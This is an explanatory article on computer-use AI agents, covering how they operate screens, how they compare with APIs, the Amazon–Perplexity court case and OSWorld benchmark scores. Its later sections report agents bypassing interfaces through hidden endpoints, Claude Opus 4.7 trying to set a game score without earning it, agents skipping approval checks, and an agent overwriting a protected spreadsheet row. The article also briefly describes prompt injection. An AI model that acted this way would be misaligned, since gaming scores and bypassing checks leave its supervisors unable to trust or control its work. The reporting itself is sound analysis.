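# Can general AI agents that act through human interfaces automate work while humans supervise?

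## What is being claimed, and where does the idea come from?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software the way an office worker does, by looking at the screen, moving a pointer and typing. Because it needs only the interface that people already use, one agent could in principle work in a spreadsheet, a booking site and a payroll system. Some people in the AI industry expect such agents to carry out most of the steps in office work while people direct and check them. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, has described this expectation in interviews and posts since 2022.

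Filing an expense report is a good example of the work in question. An employee comes back from a trip with a hotel invoice in her email and a photo of a taxi receipt, and she has to enter both in a web form, with a date, an amount and a category for each. The task is easy and is done entirely on a screen.

If she hands the job to an agent, a language model makes the decisions. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large number of examples to predict text, and often images too. By itself it only produces a reply. An agent is a language model in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with an action such as a click on "New expense", and the program performs the click and sends a new picture. This repeats until the report is ready or the agent stops without finishing it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about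 language models, distinguishes this kind of agent, a model that runs tools in a loop, from one that could replace a human employee and would go on learning in the job. He saw no prospect of the employee replacement in 2025, but good agents of the looping kind had already arrived for programming.

The human interface is the set of windows, buttons and forms that the agent works through. Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API) instead, a defined set of commands by which one program calls another without a screen. Through an API, the taxi fare would travel as a short structured message with the amount and date in fixed fields. But somebody has to build the API, maintain it and give outsiders access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint about European banking from Sebastian Siemiatkowski, head of the payments company Klarna, who has a commercial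 interest in the matter. Siemiatkowski says that the rules push outside tools off the banks' websites and onto their APIs, and that the banks have broken those APIs on purpose. The ordinary website is appealing because a bank cannot let it decay without losing its human customers.

The employee supervises the agent and is responsible for its work, either while it runs or once the work is delivered. She may answer a question (was the dinner with a client?), type in her own password, or compare the total with her receipts before the report goes to the finance department. This is a form of mixed autonomy, in which machines do most of the action and people direct, check or take over. A driver monitoring a car's lane-keeping system has a similar role.

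### Karpathy's version of the thesis

Karpathy's argument starts from the fact that people built their surroundings for themselves. In *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the screen, keyboard and mouse the universal interface of the digital world, and the humanoid body its equivalent in the physical world. Stairs and door handles suit a body with legs and hands, and an expense form suits someone who can read and click. A machine that can do the same things can use what already exists, without a special connector for each program or a special robot for each door. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes the same situation as a home advantage for people, which he expects to pass. Developers still have to fit language models to older infrastructure, and most physical tasks assume fingers and opposable thumbs.

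The idea predates the language models that made it plausible. Andrej Karpathy described some of the history in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In OpenAI's early years, most of its researchers were training agents on video games. Karpathy doubted that games would lead to anything like an accountant, and he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. This was part of the company's Universe project, which, like the related World of Bits, was a forerunner of today's agents. He now thinks the attempt came far too early. Such an agent began by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random, and it learned only when it happened to earn a reward. Random clicking will practically never complete an expense report, so the agent had almost no rewards to learn from. Developers now start with a language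 model, which has already learned something about what forms and receipts are, and then train it to use a computer.

By January 2025 OpenAI had a product of this type, called Operator, and Karpathy responded to it in a post on X. According to Global Advisors, a consultancy that quotes part of the post and paraphrases the rest, he compared agents like Operator in the digital world to humanoid robots in the physical world. In both, he argued, automation grows gradually and people become high-level supervisors of low-level machine work. He expected this to happen sooner in the digital world because flipping bits costs about a thousandth as much as moving atoms, though he also saw a very large market in the physical world. The obstacles he named included the poor integration of images, video and sound with language models, and the difficulty of very long tasks. Others were announcing a year of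 agents, but he wrote of a decade, 2025 to 2035, by the end of which a person might start up whole organizations of Operators to run a company.

Karpathy's figure for bits and atoms has changed. In a March 2026 interview, he called bits "a million times easier" than atoms, according to *The End of Coding*, an unofficial summary. Cost and ease are different quantities, and the thousandfold difference between the two figures suggests that both express a strong conviction about the order of events rather than a measurement.

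Not everyone accepts the order either. The roboticist Eric Jang (2024) argued that if robots and language models face the same engineering and infrastructure problems, then general AI with and without a body should arrive at roughly the same time. He considered the robot hardware ready and the necessary research already published. His premise may not hold, since a program can often restore a deleted file but a robot cannot undo dropping a glass. Even if Jang is right, this doesn't undermine Karpathy's thesis about office work, which depends on whether agents can do the work at an acceptable price, not on when robots arrive.

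In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy, despite his reputation as an enthusiast, told Patel that companies did not yet employ agents as they employ interns because the agents "just don't work". They lacked intelligence, could not retain what someone had told them, and could not properly use a computer. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and his estimate of ten years was an intuitive one, based on some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail. He also described an "autonomy slider", which lets a firm increase the machine's share of a job as the machine improves, and imagined call-centre staff who each supervise perhaps five agents. For expense reports, a low setting might mean that the agent reads the amounts off the receipts and the employee does the rest. At a high setting, the employee might see only the reports that the agent flags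 as uncertain.

The slider helps reconcile some of his statements that otherwise seem inconsistent. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?*, a summary of one of his talks, describes "partial autonomy" tools that extend a person's abilities, as a powered suit would, with the AI producing work in small portions that a human can check quickly. A company run by Operators would be far more autonomous. The two ideas are consistent only as positions on one scale, which leaves open how quickly work would move from one to the other.

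Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long unless Karpathy used "agent" to mean something close to a full human replacement. He thought missing context and trouble with the details of computer use were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that developers could fix much of this quickly if they put in the work. Karpathy soon moved some way towards this view. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his view that agents crossed a threshold of coherence in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that he went from writing about 80% of his own code to delegating about 80% of it. This is one expert's account of his own programming work. Coding agents mostly read and edit text files and run typed commands, so his change of mind is good evidence about language models in loops but weak evidence about agents that have to use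 graphical interfaces.

### The products

Anthropic released the first of the current products in October 2024, a test version of "computer use" that let its Claude models operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked inside a web browser and was at first available only to Pro subscribers. In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, a reporter who spent an afternoon using Operator found it slow, frustrating and expensive for shopping and research errands. In October 2025 OpenAI added an "agent mode" to its own browser, Atlas, and Willison compared the experience to watching someone who had never used a computer learn to handle a mouse. Computer use moved from preview to general availability during 2026.

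Operator already had mixed autonomy. According to Zvi, the launch version asked for permission before any step the user could not reverse, such as completing a booking, and asked the user what to do when a requested restaurant table was unavailable. The user could take control at any time and had to do so to enter passwords and payment details. On tasks OpenAI considered risky, such as email, the agent stopped whenever the user switched to another tab. It could run several ordinary tasks in the background at once, which mattered because it was slower than a person who knew the website.

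### Four claims that can fail separately

Karpathy's thesis joins together several claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The broadest claim is that a single interface reaches most digital work. An agent that can see an expense form can fill it in, but it may have no way of finding out who was at the dinner if only the employee remembers. Wei counts such private knowledge among the few lasting advantages people have. It is also unclear how much work is digital. According to Zvi, Karpathy said in the Patel interview that pure knowledge work is only 10–20% of the economy. Zvi disputed this with two figures from a language model, 31% of American workers in 2010, from a McKinsey study, and an estimate of 30–35% for pure knowledge work. A share of workers is not the same measure as a share of the economy, and a chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, so the amount of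 digital work remains uncertain by a factor of two or three.

Digital action also has to be cheap enough. A click costs far less than moving a robot arm, but that doesn't show whether an agent can file the report for less than the employee's time is worth, or for less than a script that calls the expense system's API. Early users of Operator raised this objection. One user quoted by Zvi found it ten times faster to have a coding assistant write a script than to watch the agent click around.

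It must also be possible to train agents for the work. The failure of the early keyboard-and-mouse project shows that an agent can have the right interface and a clear goal and still learn nothing. Language models removed that obstacle. But Karpathy also told Patel that agents do badly when a task differs from what is on the internet. A company's expense system differs in this way because it has private categories and local rules about alcohol, so skill on public websites may only partly carry over to it.

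Finally, people have to be able to supervise the agents well and still save time overall, and these two demands conflict. OpenAI's own tests of Operator, as Zvi reports them, found errors in 13% of standard tasks and serious errors, such as an email to the wrong person, in 5%. Requests for confirmation cut those rates by 90%, but each one takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Zvi expected users to cut back on checking. Someone whose agent gets the groceries right five times in a row will check less carefully the sixth time, and by the twentieth will not check at all. A reader of his post objected that checking a finished basket is more tiring than filling it, because all the small decisions come at once. An expense report with thirty lines would pose the same problem.

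Supervision also requires attention and skill. Prompt injection is the trick of planting text on a web page that a model then obeys as an instruction. When Atlas came out, Willison could find no clear defence against it beyond expecting the user to watch the agent closely, though OpenAI's head of security published a fuller explanation the next day. A person who takes over a task must also be able to do it. The Decoder points out that a programmer who reviews code well may lose the ability to write it, since judging and producing are different skills. If an employer has one clerk oversee a whole department's expense reports, that clerk must stay attentive and competent while supervising enough agents for the arrangement to save money.

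## How does an agent operate a computer through its screen, and when is an API better?

At each step, the model receives a screenshot, reasons in writing about what it shows and what is left to do, and then chooses an action. The program performs the action and waits briefly for the page to load before taking the next screenshot. Unlike a person, who watches the screen continuously, the agent usually gets one still image per step, so it misses a message that appears for two seconds between screenshots.

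Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write this cycle as two formulas. The context cₜ is everything the model has to work with at step t, including the instructions, the earlier actions and what came of them. The model chooses its next action from that context:

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

Here π stands for the model, which assigns a probability to each possible action, and the sign ~ means that the action is a draw from those probabilities. The same screen can therefore lead to different clicks on different runs. The result of the action, oₜ, then joins the context:

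cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

For a computer-use agent, the observation oₜ is the new screenshot. Wang and colleagues take an idea from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control, that a system can correct itself if it uses its results to make its next decision, and that errors usually accumulate if it doesn't.

### Three steps of an expense report

Suppose the expense system fills a window 1,280 pixels wide and 800 pixels high. Two numbers give a position in the window, first the distance from the left edge and then the distance from the top. The agent has to enter a taxi fare of €23.40.

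The first screenshot shows a list of old reports, with a "New expense" button at the upper right. The model outputs a note that no form is open, followed by a command to left-click at (1104, 148). The program clicks there, and the next screenshot shows an empty form.

The model clicks the Amount box in the left column, at (412, 356), and types "23.40". The form uses a decimal comma and treats the point as a thousands separator, so the new screenshot shows 2.340,00. The model can compare this amount with the receipt, select the contents of the box and type "23,40".

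Next it clicks the Category box at (412, 428), and a menu opens with "Travel, air", "Travel, local" and "Meals". The model first receives these options and their positions in the screenshot taken after the click. It then clicks "Travel, local" at (430, 492).

An agent needs only a few kinds of action for all this. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a kit, built from parts costing less than $30, that lets an agent on one computer control another computer or a phone by imitating a physical mouse and keyboard. To connect Anthropic's Claude to it, Bigham had to support six requests: take a screenshot, left-click, type text, press a key combination, move the pointer and wait. Other products add scrolling and dragging.

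In Bigham's kit, the agent clicks by sending a short message with two coordinates, and the kit replies "success". That reply confirms only that the hardware sent the click. The agent gets the same reply if the button was greyed out or the click missed it, so it has to check the next screenshot to see whether the click worked.

### Finding the right place on the screen

Grounding is the step of turning an intention, such as "open the category menu", into a point on the screen. A model can interpret a form correctly and still click a few pixels too low, on the wrong row. Researchers test grounding separately by giving a model a screenshot and a description and checking the point it returns. Bigham cites a score of 94.5% for the open model Qwen3-VL on ScreenSpot, one such test, which he considers nearly saturated. A model with that score still misses about one target in eighteen, and an expense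 report takes dozens of clicks.

His own trials went less well. He tried two agents, one using Claude and one using a smaller model on a local computer, on Android, iOS, Mac and Windows. Both struggled to locate things on large desktop screens, and the recommended remedy of shrinking the picture to under 1,000 pixels a side didn't help. These were informal trials without success rates, so they provide little evidence of how often today's best agents miss. They suggest that a high score on a grounding test may not carry over to a large office monitor.

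If the program shrinks the screenshot, it also has to convert the model's coordinates back to the screen's. For example, if it halves the width and height of a 2,560 by 1,600 pixel screenshot, it must convert the model's (412, 356) to (824, 712) before clicking. An error in this conversion makes almost every click land in the wrong place. Bigham had a harder version of the problem, because a physical mouse reports only how far it has moved, not where the pointer is. His kit pushes the pointer into the top left corner and counts from there in steps of ten pixels, which are small enough that the operating system doesn't speed the pointer up.

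An agent can avoid much of this by reading a description of the screen instead of its pixels. A browser turns a web page's code into a structured list of headings, boxes and buttons. Operating systems provide a similar list, called the accessibility tree, mainly so that screen-reading software can describe programs to blind users. With either list, the model can specify the element named "submit", and the software finds where it is on the screen.

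The quality of the lists depends on the labels that developers put in them. Bigham cites studies that found at least one labelling error on more than 90% of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages, and many pages had tens or hundreds. A decorative icon without a label does no harm, but an unlabelled "Submit" button can stop an agent that depends on labels. Some programs also draw their contents as a single picture, and a remote desktop window may provide only pixels.

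Many agents therefore combine the two. On 1 October 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) released a preview of computer use for its Copilot assistant. The feature works from both a program's accessible content and its appearance, and GitHub demonstrates it with an expense report.

### Long tasks and batches of actions

Every step adds a screenshot to the context. If the program sends the full history each time, the model processes one screenshot at the first step, two at the second, and so on, for a total of 465 over thirty steps. Keeping only the latest three reduces the total to 87. But by step ten, the model no longer has the amount from a hotel invoice the agent opened at step four, unless it wrote the amount down.

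A long history can also make an agent lose track of its instructions, which Wang and colleagues call goal drift. As intermediate results and error messages accumulate, the original task makes up less and less of what the model is working from, and the model begins to satisfy local requirements instead. For example, an employee might tell the agent to omit the minibar charge from a report. Thirty lines later, the agent meets a form that rejects any report whose total differs from the hotel invoice, and it adds the minibar to make the numbers match. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the task at intervals, keeping an explicit list of current goals, and passing the case to a person when the goal no longer seems to fit. They also describe "feedback blindness", in which a model continues with its earlier plan as if the last result had not arrived. To prevent this, they recommend making the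 model acknowledge each result before it plans the next action. They base these recommendations on control theory and the engineering literature, and do not measure how much each would help.

Batching actions shortens the history. When the whole form is visible, the model can return several actions in one reply, such as clicking Amount, typing the figure, pressing Tab and typing the date. The program performs them in order and takes one screenshot at the end, so one call to the model replaces several. Even Bigham's kit batches a few actions, with a single command that opens the system's search box, types a program's name and presses Enter.

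But the agent can't correct itself within a batch. Choosing "Meals" might insert a box for guests' names and push everything below it down by 60 pixels, so that a later click in the same batch lands on the wrong field. Batching is safe for text boxes that stay in place, but risky for menus, pop-ups and anything that ends with clicking "Submit". Bigham also found that devices mishandled commands that arrived faster than a person would send them, so he added pauses of about a tenth of a second.

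### How the screen compares with APIs and the command line

An agent can also control a computer by typing text commands at the command line. This suits work on files, such as renaming forty receipts or adding up a column of numbers.

| | Screen | API | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly everything a person can see and operate | Only the functions the owner has built and opened to the caller | Files, scripts and programs that accept typed commands |
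| Speed | Often one model call for every click or two | One call can carry a complete entry | One command can process hundreds of files |
| Reliability | Depends on grounding and on when the page finishes loading | Fixed field names, until the owner changes the API | Exact, though one wrong command can damage many files |
| Feedback | A picture that the model has to interpret | A status code, often with a reason for any failure | Text output and an error code |
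| Reversibility | Often a draft, an undo button or a confirmation page | Depends on whether the owner built a command to cancel | Deleted files usually skip the recycle bin |

The number of steps accounts for much of the difference in reliability. If an agent performs each step correctly 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes thirty steps without an error only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Real agents do recover from some mistakes, as with the decimal comma, so they finish more often than this at the same error rate. But a single API call has far fewer points of failure, and when the expense system rejects a category code, it usually returns the reason in words.

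The comparison is less one-sided for reversibility. Form designers expect people to make mistakes, so they add warnings and a final page that shows the total. An API call may skip these and submit the report at once. The final page also gives supervisors a convenient place to check the work.

APIs would still be the obvious choice for most routine entries if they were always available, but much business software has none that an outside agent can use. Some of it was written before APIs were common, and its owner sees no return in adding one to a working system. Sometimes an API exists but covers only part of the program, requires a more expensive licence, or needs an administrator's approval that an individual employee can't get. Some owners would rather not give outside programs access at all, as in the banking dispute that Klarna's chief executive described. GitHub presents its new feature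 as a way into "legacy and GUI-only software", meaning old programs and those with only a graphical interface.

Businesses automated such programs long before language models. Robotic process automation (RPA) software replays a scripted series of clicks and keystrokes. A simple script for the taxi fare would click the "New expense" button at (1104, 148), wait two seconds, click at (412, 356) and type the fare. If the supplier adds a banner 60 pixels high to the top of the page, the button moves to (1104, 208). The script still clicks at the old position, which is now empty space, so no form opens and the fare isn't entered.

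A sturdier script finds the button by its label in the page code, so it will still work with the banner but fail when a developer changes the label. Another searches the screenshot for a small saved picture of the button, using a function like the one in Bigham's kit, but this may fail if the colour scheme changes. Bigham describes a long series of attempts to make recorded commands withstand such small changes. A language model has an advantage because it can identify the button by meaning, so it will probably still find "New expense" if the supplier renames it "Add cost" and moves it to the left. The script is cheaper and does the same thing every time, so it may well be the better tool for ten thousand identical entries in a program that rarely changes.

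### Agents that use both

An agent can have both a screen and an API. Many developers now connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which a program offers functions, such as "create expense", that a language model can call as tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could operate desktop programs through both the screen and MCP tools. The best agent, Agent-S2.5, completed 42.1% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps per task and 49.5% with a limit of 50. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 35.3% and 43.3% under the same limits. OpenAI's o3 completed 25.2% with the 50-step limit, less than five points more than with 15 steps.

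The benchmark also scores how well agents call tools, and the highest result was 36.6%. An agent may have a tool available and still not use it at the right moment. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The leaderboard lists only agents that had both the screen and the tools, so it can't show how much the tools contributed.

When Anthropic gave Claude control of the Mac desktop, first as a research preview, it said that Claude would start with its existing connections to programs such as Slack and the calendar, and would take over the screen only when no other interface was available. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* describes the screen as a fallback.

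*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), by the start-up Steelman Labs, argues that agents succeed mostly by avoiding the interface. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks. The best model completed about a fifth of them in July 2026. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code to find the internal address that receives bookings, then sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. To combine two images, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script instead of using the image editor. In a task that required playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without earning it.

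Steelman Labs objects to bypassing the interface for three reasons. Some work can be done only through the interface. Software may malfunction when a program uses it in a way its designers didn't intend. And working out a site's hidden commands is harder than clicking, so an agent that could click well would be cheaper and more reliable. The company points to WebGames, a collection of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction times and hand control. People succeed at more than 95% of them, and language models do far worse. Steelman Labs attributes this to the screenshot cycle, in which a very large model controls every small movement, and wants a separate, faster system for those movements.

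Steelman Labs is developing such a system, so it has a reason to present the current design as a dead end. Its examples show that capable agents sometimes bypass the interface, but not that they solved most of the tasks this way, as it claims, or that clicking would have been more efficient. Sending one message to a server may make sense if it replaces a dozen uncertain clicks. In the OSWorld 2.0 figures that Steelman Labs reproduces, most of an agent's actions go to locating things on the screen and operating the controls, which is a good reason to reduce both.

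The game is more worrying because an agent that writes directly to a system can skip the checks that the interface would have applied. An agent filing an expense report could enter a dinner above the limit without triggering the warning that sends it to a manager, or could mark the report as approved. A supervisor watching the screen would see nothing unusual. An API that the company has designed for outside use can enforce the same limits as the form, so the main danger is hidden routes that an agent finds for itself.

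The reply to Steelman Labs is that the screen can make an agent general even if the agent rarely uses it. For example, an employee's hotel may offer invoices only on its website, while her company's expense system has a good API. An agent limited to APIs can't fetch the invoice, but one that can also use the screen can download it from the website and send the figures through the API. If she stays at a different hotel on her next trip, nobody has to build a new connection. Karpathy's description of the screen as a universal interface is therefore right about coverage, although the screen is often not the best way to get a particular result. The reply depends on the agent using the screen reliably and quickly. If it misses the download button or takes ten minutes to find it, the employee will fetch the invoice herself.

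### When the site owner says no

The hotel could also refuse to deal with the agent. An API's owner decides who gets a key. An agent in a customer's own browser needs no key, because it uses her login and sends the same kinds of requests she would. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether a site owner can keep such an agent out.

Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and insisted that its agents identify themselves. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant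 and block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart.

Amazon said Perplexity's shopping assistant put customer accounts at risk. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both motives could be real. A shop that earns money from ads customers see before checkout can lose revenue when an agent goes straight there.

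In March 2026 a federal judge, Chesney, barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. Courthouse News reports that she thought Perplexity faced less hardship than Amazon, since Comet could still be used everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days, on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

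On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside, for reasons that depended on the control loop. The court, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), said the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. In their view the user accessed Amazon with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken the law. Ropes & Gray explain that the court also worried Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

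The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges declining to set up a general legal regime for agents and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns of greater risk for agents that do not route their communications through the user's computer. An agent running in a browser on its maker's servers could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one on the user's computer, even if both click the same buttons.

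Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service, and an earlier case suggests how much that can matter. The data company hiQ won an important ruling under the CFAA against LinkedIn in 2022, then lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon can also block agents it detects. It began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that customers who sent Muse to the shop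 saw a notice saying that unauthorized agents violate the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

So in office work, an agent's access will vary from site to site. A company can allow agents into the systems it runs, but the owners of the airline, hotel and supplier websites its employees also use decide whether to allow agents there, and they may change their minds at any time.

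The day after the Muse block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss it, but the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge cut some of the claims but let Amazon proceed with those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, much may depend on whether the phone version contacts Amazon from the user's device or from Perplexity's servers.

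## How much work can these agents finish today?

Researchers measure how much work agents can finish by giving them fixed sets of tasks on a working computer and checking the results. The best-known set is *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, which has 369 tasks in web browsers, office programs, image editors and similar software. Each task begins from a prepared state, such as an open document with the cursor on a particular line. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the computer, such as whether the right file exists with the right contents.

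People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, and the best early agent completed about 12%. The early agents often clicked in the wrong place or didn't know how a program worked. By July 2025 the best score had risen to 60.76%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, had just repaired it. About ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block agents as robots, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and a fair script had to accept the answer whether or not the blank line between them was also double-spaced.

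Agents then overtook the human score of 72.36%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the first verified score above this came in December 2025, from an agent that made ten attempts at each task and kept one. The leaderboard is a copy of the official results, and Yutori has its own computer-use agent. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and an agent that could also run code had reached 90.2%.

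These high scores show that agents can operate common programs, which they could not do in 2024, but not that they can do office work. The human figure is only a rough comparison for the current tasks because it comes from the 2024 study, before the repairs. More importantly, the tasks are tiny. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and a typical instruction is to switch off Bluetooth or to copy a picture from the desktop into a document. Filing an expense report takes dozens of such actions, and the employee also has to work out which ones the report needs.

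### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder benchmark, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original. The agent works with desktop programs and with private copies of 31 websites, including email, a bank and a team chat. These copies don't change between runs, which avoids some of the faults that XLANG Lab repaired in 2025.

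In one task, the agent reads a guide to the company's rules and account codes, then fills in an expense claim on an old reimbursement portal. It has to find the correct amount among messy receipts and match the purchases to emails and bank charges. The instructions leave out some of the employee's details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. A second language model plays the user and answers only from facts the designers have given it.

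Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which are conditions that the final state of the computer must meet. Scripts check most of them, and language models judge the rest, which account for about 12% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent meets, with some counting for more than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. If an expense claim had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent got one account code wrong, it would earn a partial score of 96% and no credit for full completion.

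XLANG Lab gave the agents up to 500 steps per task. Some could send several actions in one step, and others only one.

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
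| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The best agent finished about a fifth of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 each. Its average partial score across all tasks was 54.8%. Since a finished task scores 100%, the unfinished tasks must have averaged about 43%, so most of them needed much more than a final correction.

A partial score is also a poor predictor of full completion. GPT-5.5 and the Opus 4.7 agent with several actions per step had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%. Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. These two models finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

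The benchmark only approximates real office work. Companies rarely publish their internal procedures, so a small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned the jobs from tutorials, manuals, online discussions and their own experience. Two other people then completed each task to check that it was possible and fairly scored. These checks should catch impossible tasks, but they don't measure how often an accountant or a travel clerk does tasks like these.

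### Scores since June 2026

Newer models have done much better. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark's development. It fully completed 44.33% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second, with 39.25% fully completed, and OpenAI's best model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed 27.34%.

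The exact Opus 5 result is uncertain because the same board has a second entry for the model with the same settings, at 31.43% full completion and a 68.31% partial score, with no explanation for the difference. The higher completion figure can't be a share of all 108 tasks, because 48 successes would make 44.44%. Snorkel AI may have left some tasks out, since 43 successes in 97 tasks would fit, or it may have averaged several runs. Even the lower entry is about 1.5 times the best result in XLANG Lab's paper, so the improvement is real.

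For some of the newest models, the scores in circulation are partial ones. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which combines official results with others the company has found, gave Claude Fable 5.1 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 72.6% in early September. It lists no full completion rates, and Astra could easily be finishing less than half of the tasks. The five-point gap between the two models doesn't mean much, because Opus 5's own partial scores vary by more than that, at 68.3%, 70.6% and 77.7% across the two leaderboards.

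The results in XLANG Lab's table are comparable because they come from the same version of the tasks, the same 500-step limit and the same graders. Results from elsewhere often differ in at least one of these. According to Steel, another site that tracks the benchmark, its own table mixes runs by the benchmark's creators, by companies testing their own models and by outside collaborators. The step limit can change scores substantially. When Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, it finished 4.6% of the tasks within 150 steps and 13% within 300, while GPT-5.5 finished 13% under either limit.

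Tests can also give agents different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests an agent that can use the command line as well as the screen. It also uses the same Qwen model to do the work, simulate the user and grade the checkpoints that need judgment, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both simulated user and grader. The *LongHorizon-Harness* test may still show that the agent is useful, but its score shouldn't be ranked with XLANG Lab's.

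### How the agents fail

XLANG Lab also studied the recorded runs to find out what went wrong. The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of the task as a whole.

Some agents forgot a requirement from the original instructions, such as a file format or a rule for naming files. Others lost details they had found earlier in the task. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but submitted the claim with some of the daily allowances and attachments wrong. Agents often kept such details only in their running notes, which became shorter and vaguer as the task went on.

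The agents also missed new information. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message changes one of the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 failed differently, by editing the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwriting a protected row instead of adding new ones.

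When information was missing, agents tended to guess or carry on without it. One task involves applying for a DS-2019, a form that exchange visitors to the United States need for their visa. The user hasn't supplied all the financial evidence. The agent can ask for it, but the weaker agents submitted the application incomplete.

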